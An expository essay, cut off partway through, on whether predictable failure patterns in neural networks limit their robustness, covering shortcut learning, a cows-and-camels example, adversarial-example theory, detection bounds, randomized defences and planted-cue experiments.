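# Whether predictable failure patterns in neural networks limit their robustness

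## The question, its terms and a worked example

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure fits to examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks label photographs, transcribe speech, help steer cars and produce chatbots' text. They all make mistakes, often in patterns: a network fails repeatedly on the same sort of input, and networks that different people trained separately fail on the same sorts of input.

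Researchers disagree about what the patterns mean. One common reading is pessimistic, and it has three steps:

1. The errors of neural networks follow a pattern.
2. The pattern shows that the network uses a surface rule, which reaches the answer from cues that merely accompany it (grass, say, as a sign of "cow").
3. A surface rule puts a ceiling on robustness, that is, on how far accuracy holds when inputs change in ways that should not change the right answer.

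Any of the steps can fail on its own. The errors may have less pattern than people assumed, or the pattern may come from something other than a surface rule. The ceiling may also apply only to one trained network, not to neural networks in general. The conclusion would then be much weaker, because different data or a different training method could raise the ceiling. People who use the argument often don't say which ceiling they mean.

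### What "predictable" and "robust" mean

An error can be predictable in three senses. It is *repeatable* if the same model gives the same wrong answer each time it runs on the same input. It is *forecastable* if an observer can tell from the input, before seeing the answer, that the model is likely to fail. It is *shared* if separately trained models fail on the same input, often with the same wrong answer. An error can easily have one of these properties without another. A program with no randomness repeats every error it makes, including errors nobody could have forecast. If a model guesses at random among a thousand labels whenever a picture is blurred, its failures on blurred pictures are forecastable but not repeatable, because the wrong answer changes from run to run.

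A predictable system is also not necessarily reliable, since, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, its failures could themselves be predictable. Forecasting an error rate is easier than forecasting a particular error. Someone who knows that a classifier gets 5% of pictures wrong still can't tell whether it will get a given picture wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stresses this difference and calls for forecasts about particular cases, because average accuracy is too coarse a guide to when a system is fit to use.

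*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) distinguishes the two main kinds of robustness: robustness to small changes that an adversary makes, and robustness to larger shifts in the data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a model is trained in a source environment and deployed in a different target environment. It notes that standard training, which optimises performance only in the source, offers no protection against the mismatch.

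The two kinds have different formulas. Write $R^e(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$ in environment $e$. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, measure failure under shift by the worst environment in some set:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^e(f)$$

For adversaries, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the maximum inside the average. With an error count $\ell$ (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted changes to the input $x$, their formula becomes

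$$R^{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

In a distribution shift, the environment changes as a whole and inputs then come from it at random, whereas an attacker examines each input and picks the most damaging change to it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a work of philosophy, instead treats deliberate manipulation as a type of distribution shift.

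An *adversarial example* usually means an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, altered or not. They sort attackers by what they are allowed to do. The most restricted attacker is given a random picture and may make only changes that no human could detect. A less restricted attacker may make visible changes that preserve the picture's content, and the least restricted may submit any input. A claim of adversarial robustness therefore means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do.

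Robustness also differs from accuracy. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines it as consistency between performance in training and in testing, and accepts the odd consequence that a model that does badly in both counts as robust. For example, a model that guessed by coin toss would be robust in this sense because its expected accuracy would be the same in both.

The remaining term is *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data on which they fail. Some fail on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top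 right or bottom left of the picture, and moons always appear in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate the classes, so testing on more pictures from the same source cannot show which of these a network has learned to use.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports no agreed formal definition of a shortcut and lists three in use: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that an adversary can easily break. Under the paper's own definition, if some feature fully determines the label, every classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has a shortcut relative to that feature. The inference from errors to shortcuts then holds for any imperfect classifier, so it does little to identify which ones are fragile.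 The definition of Geirhos and colleagues is narrower and testable, so it is better for judging the argument. It defines a rule as a shortcut with respect to some distribution shift.

### Three classifiers of cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic reading with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can do well by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The example of cows on beaches comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), and the camels were added later. Arjovsky and colleagues call the link between cows and grass spurious because nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a small numerical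 problem, whose settings suggest why training might favour the landscape. The animal part of each input is scaled by 0.01 and the background part by 1, so a rule that relies on the animal alone needs very large weights.

Now attach some numbers. Half the photographs show cows and half show camels. In training, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Three classifiers all score 95%, for different reasons:

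- The background classifier ignores the animal. It outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and is wrong about the 5% of animals that stand in the wrong place.
- The noisy classifier uses the animal's shape, but on each run it has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, whatever the picture.
- The breed-blind classifier also uses shape, and is right about everything except belted cattle, a breed with a white band round the middle. It always labels them "camel". They make up 5% of all the animals.

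Next, suppose the background is independent of the animal, so that cows and camels are equally likely to stand on sand. If a fraction $g$ of the photographs show grass, the background classifier correctly labels the cows on grass, which are $g/2$ of the total, and the camels on sand, which are $(1-g)/2$. These add up to one half for any $g$, so its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than the coin toss. The other two classifiers never used the background, so they stay at 95%.

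The background classifier and the breed-blind classifier both fail predictably. Each repeats its mistake when shown the same picture again, and an observer who knows its rule can predict which pictures it will get wrong. The background classifier fails on cows on sand and camels on grass, and the breed-blind classifier fails on belted cattle. For the noisy classifier, only the error rate is predictable. Whether different networks share errors depends on facts the example doesn't specify. A second network trained on the same photographs might well learn to use the same easy background cue. It would share the breed-blindness only if the photographs caused it, rather than an accident of one training run. Two independent copies of the noisy classifier would both be wrong on only 0.25% of pictures.

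Two classifiers with repeatable, forecastable errors therefore end up 45 percentage points apart in accuracy under the same shift. Each classifier's accuracy depends on how common the inputs it gets wrong are. Mixing the backgrounds raises the share of misplaced animals from 5% to 50% but doesn't change the share of belted cattle. A different shift would hurt the breed-blind classifier instead. Its accuracy would be 40% at a farm where 60% of the animals are belted cattle.

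An attacker changes the picture again. Suppose that the attacker gets one attempt per animal.

| Classifier | Training conditions | Backgrounds independent of the animal | Attacker may change the background only | Attacker may choose animal and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breed-blind | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

An attacker who can choose the inputs can defeat both predictable classifiers every time, by submitting cows on sand to one and belted cattle to the other. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, makes this point in a passage under his own name, writing that for security the number of errors often matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Choosing inputs doesn't help against the noisy classifier, but repeated attempts do. The attacker has a better than even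 chance of at least one error within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting ordinary inputs and hoping for a mistake.

The breed-blind classifier has patterned errors but survives the change of background, so a pattern of errors doesn't prove that a network uses a surface rule or has low robustness. It may still be evidence of fragility, if most patterned errors in practice come from something like the background classifier. The example doesn't settle whether they do, because it stipulates which rule each classifier uses, whereas an investigator with a real network has to infer the rule from the errors. A defender of the pessimistic reading could also object that a network which mislabels every belted cow was never using shape, only some cue that tracks shape on most breeds. Resolving that objection would require examining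 the mechanism or running a test designed to separate the two rules.

### The competing views

On the *shallow-rule view*, predictable errors reveal rules that limit robustness. Geirhos and colleagues, the clearest source for this view, argue that many seemingly unrelated failures are connected because networks follow unintended shortcuts, and they call generalisation and robustness "the flip side of shortcut learning". Beery and colleagues likewise took poor transfer between datasets to suggest mostly rote pattern-matching, with little abstraction of visual concepts. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* supports the view philosophically, arguing that a model is safe to rely on only if it produces the right answer for the right reason. A background classifier is right for a reason that a small change in circumstances removes. Some writers also reason in the other direction, from robustness to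 the kind of rule learned. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* takes the ability to handle shifts as a sign that a model has gone beyond surface patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's own definition, under which the coin toss is robust.

People who hold this view differ considerably on how fixed the limit is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend better tests and better training, and don't claim that neural networks are incapable of anything deeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took a stronger position in a 2018 exchange reproduced in the forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He expected gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error) to leave odd flaws in the learned function that a powerful search could find and no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment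 researcher, replied that getting every small variation of an image right probably takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. He thought that with enough of both, training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns would probably work.

If the shallow-rule view is right, then among models with equal ordinary accuracy, those with more regular errors should lose more accuracy under a shift. Removing the suspected cue should also bring accuracy down towards chance. The hard version also requires the losses to persist as data and training methods improve and networks grow.

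The *fragile-feature view* places the cause in the data. Ilyas and colleagues hold that networks are vulnerable to adversaries because they are sensitive to patterns that predict the label even on fresh data, but that a small perturbation can reverse. A cow detector might, for example, rely on a faint coat texture that people can't see but that every cow has, whether it stands in a pasture or on a beach. The detector would still work when the background changed, but an attacker could defeat it by retouching a few pixels. The view also offers an explanation for shared errors, since two networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns. On this account, the weakness comes from training for accuracy alone, and a different objective could remove it.

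The view has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile patterns are useful in the way natural features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. The view also overlaps somewhat with the shallow-rule view, because Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcuts, but the two lead to different predictions. If the fragile-feature view is right, a network that learns from the fragile patterns alone should still do well on ordinary pictures, networks that share training data should share errors, and training that penalises fragile patterns should improve robustness, perhaps while reducing accuracy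 on ordinary pictures. Blind spots peculiar to one network would count against this view.

Engineers tend to view predictable errors more favorably because they can bound and repair them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take this *engineering view* in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that making a system robust to every input may be unnecessary, and that predicting where it will succeed is a more practical goal. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a simple formula in one variable can predict when each will be reliable. Two others fail without such a simple pattern. The paper argues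 that, all else being equal, the more predictable systems are better.

The cows and camels show both the appeal of this view and a difficulty with it. A crude detector for white bands would catch every error of the breed-blind classifier, and reversing the answer on those pictures would raise its accuracy to 100%. The background classifier is harder to correct, because predicting its errors requires recognising that the animal on the sand is a cow, and a detector that could do that would make the classifier redundant. Unpredictable errors are also not always worse. Taking the majority answer from three runs of the noisy classifier on each picture raises its accuracy to about 99.3%, while repetition does not help the other two.

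The engineering view would be stronger if there were evidence that forecasts of failure made on one dataset hold on the next, and that they need only easily obtained signals available before anyone knows the right answer. Repairs would also need to last. Predicting errors would be much less useful if fixing one type regularly caused another, or if attackers found new failures as fast as engineers fixed the old ones.

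## What mathematical results say

The example of the cows and camels covers only three invented classifiers, while a theorem can cover every classifier of some type, or every possible classifier. But each theorem makes assumptions about the data and the attacker, and real photographs may not satisfy them.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

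A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. The sign of this total, the score, decides the label. Suppose an attacker may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push in the same direction. If $m$ is the mean absolute weight, the score moves by

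$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total shift grows in proportion to $n$.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and an attacker changes each input by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step scale for digital pictures. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. This would lower a score of +0.5 to −0.46 and change the picture's label. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller.

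Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks, though not linear, are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easy to train. If so, a crude attack that treats the network as linear should work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by the same small amount in whichever direction it calculates will increase the network's error. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A maxout network, a type of deep network, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

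The linear account could also explain why networks share errors. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so an attack on one network should also work on the others. To test this, they showed a shallow linear classifier the adversarial examples they had made for the maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it responds only to inputs close to particular points, matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of such cases. Both rates are well above the one in nine that independent, evenly spread errors would give. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute some of the RBF network's agreement to a linear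 component in it, and accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

This account gives the shallow-rule view some support. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village, which looks fine on natural data but turns out to be fake elsewhere. But the limit in their argument applies to linear functions, which can't stay flat around each training picture while giving different pictures different labels. A network with enough units in a hidden layer can represent a function that does both, though training isn't guaranteed to find it. The same paper reports that adversarial training made the maxout network considerably more resistant to this attack. So the limit seems to depend on how people train networks, and the argument doesn't show that it holds for every network they could train.

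*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account itself. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its adversarial copy should lie in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, which rules out the literal version. It also found that the attack's direction crosses significantly more regions than a random direction does. The adding-up argument can still hold in a weaker form, since it only needs the slopes in successive regions to agree well enough that the small pushes don't cancel. However, it doesn't explain why the attack's direction is unusually nonlinear, so linearity is probably not the whole explanation.

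### A ceiling that comes from the data

When a linear classifier has a large $\epsilon m n$, a better classifier may exist. However, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which every accurate classifier is fragile.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of one fairly reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

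$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The second part means that each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time, so it is the better choice if only ordinary accuracy matters.

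An attacker who can move each feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can turn a lean of +0.03 into one of −0.03, even though the change is tiny compared with the noise. The averaging classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The classifier that uses $x_1$ is still right 95% of the time, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against this attacker is at most

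$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses the classifier's error rate $e_m$ on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature matches the label, and its error rate $e_c$ on those where the two clash. Its overall error rate is $p\,e_m + (1-p)\,e_c$, which by assumption is at most $\delta$. If an input's label and reliable feature are both +1, the attack makes its weak features lean towards −1. The input is then statistically identical to an ordinary input with label −1 and a misleading reliable feature. The classifier answers −1 on such inputs with probability $1-e_c$, so it classifies the attacked input correctly with probability only $e_c$. The same reasoning applies with the signs reversed. Similarly, an attacked clashing input looks like an ordinary matching one, so the classifier is right on it with probability $e_m$. Accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\,e_c + (1-p)\,e_m$. For a given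 amount of ordinary error, this is largest if all the errors fall on clashing inputs. Then $e_c = \delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound.

With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$:

| Ordinary accuracy of at least | Accuracy under attack of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 percentage points. The bound is tight at 95%, because the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

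The ceiling comes from the data together with how much the attacker may change each input. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's depth, weights or training, so a deeper network or unlimited data doesn't help, and even the classifier with the highest possible ordinary accuracy is fragile. This counts against the third step of the pessimistic argument, which attributes the ceiling to a surface rule. The problem contains no deeper pattern that would have given the averaging classifier both kinds of accuracy. The robust classifier, meanwhile, has perfectly patterned errors, yet this attack doesn't lower its accuracy. It is wrong exactly when $x_1$ is misleading, it repeats each error, and it shares all of its errors with any other classifier that uses only $x_1$.

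Where a classifier ends up on the trade-off still depends on how it is trained. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features lean slightly more strongly ($\eta \geq 4/\sqrt{d}$) and $p$ is at most 0.975, a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear method, scores above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a classifier that scores $p$ on both. The problem also supports the fragile-feature view's explanation of shared errors, because any classifier trained for ordinary accuracy on these data will rely on the weak features, so one attack works on all such classifiers, even those trained on separate samples. Ilyas and colleagues later looked for the same mechanism in real pictures in their experiments on non-robust features.

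It is unclear how far the theorem applies to real pictures, because it assumes that the only feature an attacker can't change is wrong 5% of the time. People seem to recognise animals both accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs contain enough reliable information for a classifier to do the same. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle features that people are naturally insensitive to. They add that networks may depend on such features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. If so, the limit would be a property of current networks, and the theorem wouldn't show that it is permanent.

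Another limit does shrink with more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a simple model of the data, learning a robust classifier can require significantly more examples than learning an ordinary one. This fits Paul Christiano's expectation that more data would help. A network may therefore be fragile because it was trained on too little data rather than because of a permanent limit, and its errors alone wouldn't show which.

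### Detecting failures under attack

In the engineering view, networks will fail and the aim is to predict when. For attacks, this means building a detector, which is a classifier that can either label an input or reject it as suspicious. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, a detector that withstands attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size.

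Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. A detector that rejected everything would not be robust, because it would reject $x$ itself. A classifier, which cannot reject, is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels every version within that distance correctly.

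Any detector can serve as the basis of a classifier. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search the points within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on $x$, so it accepts $x$ and never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Suppose also that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find a point the detector accepts, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find a different point $x'$ first, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2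 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ wherever the detector was robust at distance $\epsilon$.

The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each binary digit three times, so that 0 becomes the codeword 000 and 1 becomes the codeword 111. A receiver can detect an error after one or two flips, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver repairs the message by picking the nearest codeword, which works after one flip but not after two. The original picture corresponds to the codeword, the altered picture to the garbled message, and step 2 to the search for the nearest codeword.

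The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and the detector still gives a label. Then the classifier gives that label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input, including the midpoint between it and $x$. That midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is right, so the label is correct. However, the detector will reject some unaltered inputs. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is only guaranteed to match the classifier's accuracy under attack.

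The construction has to find an accepted point near an altered picture, an optimisation problem that is generally intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector in a case where nobody can build an equally fast classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues, partly based on the result by Schmidt and colleagues, that a lack of data rather than computing power seems to limit robustness at present. If that is right, a claim to detect attacks reliably at distance $\epsilon$ should surprise us about as much as a claim to classify reliably at $\epsilon/2$.

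Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best available at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, was claimed to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 (measured as straight-line distance between pictures). That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another claim, about handwritten digits, covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a *different* digit, so an attacker could have replaced one with the other. The claimed figures were so high mainly because most of the developers had tested against fixed attacks, not attackers who adapted to the detector. Others had already broken several of the detectors.

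The comparison depends on what counted as a good classifier in 2022, and a breakthrough in robust classification would make some of the claims less implausible. The results for certified defences, whose robustness is proven, are harder to dismiss. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy against changes of 4/255 per input, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what one would expect from the factor of two, even though the detector was efficient.

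For the engineering view, this means that forecasting failure isn't an easy way to avoid the problem of robustness if an adversary chooses the inputs. For example, the robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' data model reads only $x_1$, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the average of the weak features disagrees with $x_1$. On ordinary inputs, this monitor catches about 99.9% of the classifier's errors and raises false alarms on only about 0.1% of its right answers. If an attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06, the monitor raises an alarm on nearly every right answer and misses nearly every wrong one, although the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise these false alarms, because it treats any rejection of an altered picture as a success. The task is harder for a forecaster that also has to recognise when the network is still right.

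The equivalence applies only to small changes that can be measured as a distance. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover adversarial patches, where an attacker replaces a whole block of the picture. It also assumes an attacker who looks for the worst case. Forecasts could still work well under ordinary distribution shift, such as fog or an unfamiliar camera, because no attacker is searching for the monitor's weak points.

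### Whether unpredictability protects

Randomising a classifier's response is a natural defence against an attacker who exploits knowledge of how it will respond. A randomised classifier might pick one of several networks at random for each input. The attacker may know all the networks and the probability of each, but not which one will be picked.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, defended this idea with game theory. They treated a two-class problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who moves the inputs, and they penalized the attacker slightly for each input moved or for the distance moved. Suppose both play fixed strategies. The attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the border between the classes to cross it, since moving the others brings a penalty and no gain.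 If every cow near the border crosses over, the strip on the cow side contains only camels, and the defender's best response is to relabel that strip as camel. This shifts the border, so the attacker needs a new attack. Pinot and colleagues proved that the game has no stable pair of fixed strategies (no pure Nash equilibrium). They also argued that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers offers a better worst-case guarantee. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixture scored 55% under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

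*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows when choosing at random among several networks helps. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two networks on the same picture, but only with different changes. The attacker has to commit to one change before a network is drawn, so the attack works half the time, whereas either network alone would always be fooled. As in the game of matching pennies, a player whose choice is known in advance always loses. In general, a mixture's error rate under attack equals the average error rate of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For each picture, the gap is the share of networks that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. If the networks' weaknesses are so similar that one change fools them all, the gap is zero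 and the mixture does no better than its best member. The shared errors in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues therefore count against this defence. They also combined twelve networks by averaging, which involves no random choice but also relies on the networks having different weaknesses. Attacks designed for the whole group still produced 91.1% errors.

Choosing a classifier at random can still reduce errors under attack. In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, no linear classifier gets its error rate under attack below 1/3, but choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability lowers it to 1/4. In an extreme example, the data consist of a single point, and there is one classifier for every direction, with a straight boundary exactly as far away as the attacker can move the point. The attacker can always defeat any single classifier by moving the point to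 its boundary, but a classifier drawn at random from all the directions almost never fails, because the attacker can move the point in only one direction.

The same paper then proves that, for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "cow" for picture $x$. Each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "cow" whenever $h(x) > \alpha$. An attacker with a camel picture wants to maximise $h$. If the highest reachable value is 0.3, the randomised classifier is wrong 30% of the time. The deterministic classifier is wrong if its threshold is below 0.3, which is true of 30% of all thresholds. The same argument applies to cow pictures, except that the attacker wants to minimise $h$. So the average error rate over all thresholds is no higher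 than that of the randomised classifier, and at least one threshold has an error rate no higher than the average.

The two papers differ in two ways that explain their apparent contradiction. First, they compare mixtures with different classifiers. A mixture can beat every member of a limited family, such as the linear classifiers, and still be no better than some deterministic classifier outside that family. In the extreme example, the thresholded classifier has a curved boundary that keeps the whole area the attacker can reach on the correct side, which no single straight line in the family can do. In practice, thresholding a mixture means taking a weighted vote among the networks instead of choosing one at random. If an attacker can fool any one of three networks on a picture but never two at once, choosing one at random fails a third of the time, while a majority vote never fails.

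The second difference is the attacker's penalty, which matters because the family of classifiers in the game of Pinot and colleagues is already very broad. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.3 for altering a picture, on a scale where a guaranteed error is worth 1. If a randomised classifier can be wrong at most 20% of the time on that picture, the attack gains at most 0.2, so a rational attacker leaves the picture alone. Against a deterministic classifier with a threshold below 0.2, the same attack is sure to succeed, so the attacker makes it. The averaging argument then fails because it relies on the attacker making the same effort in both cases. Without the penalty, the argument holds and the theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues applies.

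Neither result gives much indication of whether anyone can train such classifiers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found the existing randomised ensembles more vulnerable than their developers had claimed, so the 55% figure should be treated with caution. The paper also proves that a lottery is never less robust than its worst member, but constructs a case in which voting, by averaging two classifiers' scores, is less robust than either classifier alone.

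With three or more classes, the threshold argument fails, and a randomized classifier can be more accurate under attack than any deterministic one. Take one picture each of a cow, a camel and a horse, all equally common. For each pair, suppose the attacker can change either picture into the same ambiguous one, but no picture is reachable from all three. A deterministic classifier must assign each ambiguous picture to one animal. An animal is safe only if the classifier assigns it both of the ambiguous pictures reachable from its own picture, so at most one of the three is safe and accuracy under attack is at most 1/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two candidates on each ambiguous picture is right half the time for every animal, so its accuracy under attack is 1/2. Two classes can't produce this conflict, because two of the three pictures would share a label.

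In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to identify three conditions that a discrete data distribution must meet for randomising to help. They also constructed several distributions on which it significantly reduces the lowest achievable error rate. The reply to Pinot and colleagues therefore applies only to two-class problems. For the pessimistic argument, this means that repeatable errors don't in themselves reduce the best achievable robustness when there are two classes and attacks carry no penalty, but sometimes do when there are more classes.

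All these error rates are averages over single attempts. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually fool a randomised classifier that is sometimes wrong on a picture, as with the noisy classifier of cows and camels. A deterministic classifier that is robust on that picture withstands any number of attempts, but if it isn't robust, a change that fools it once will fool it every time.

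## Experiments that plant or correct a known shortcut

None of these theorems determines which rule a network will learn when several rules fit the training data. Researchers can test this by adding a misleading cue to the data. They then know what the cue is and can remove or reverse it without changing the rest of the input.

### Planted cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data with two classes and 50 numbers (features) per input, any one of which is enough to identify the class. One feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five ranges that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four cut-offs to use it. Shah and colleagues count a feature as simpler if it needs fewer cut-offs.

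Shuffling some of the numbers among the test inputs breaks their link with the class, which shows whether a trained network used them. Shuffling all 49 slab numbers had no effect, but shuffling the one simple number reduced the network to chance. The result was the same with 249 slab numbers. The networks could use the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple number was removed. This tendency of standard training to find simple rules is called *simplicity bias*.

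Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every image of a car and a handwritten 1 above every image of a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these images learned to rely only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

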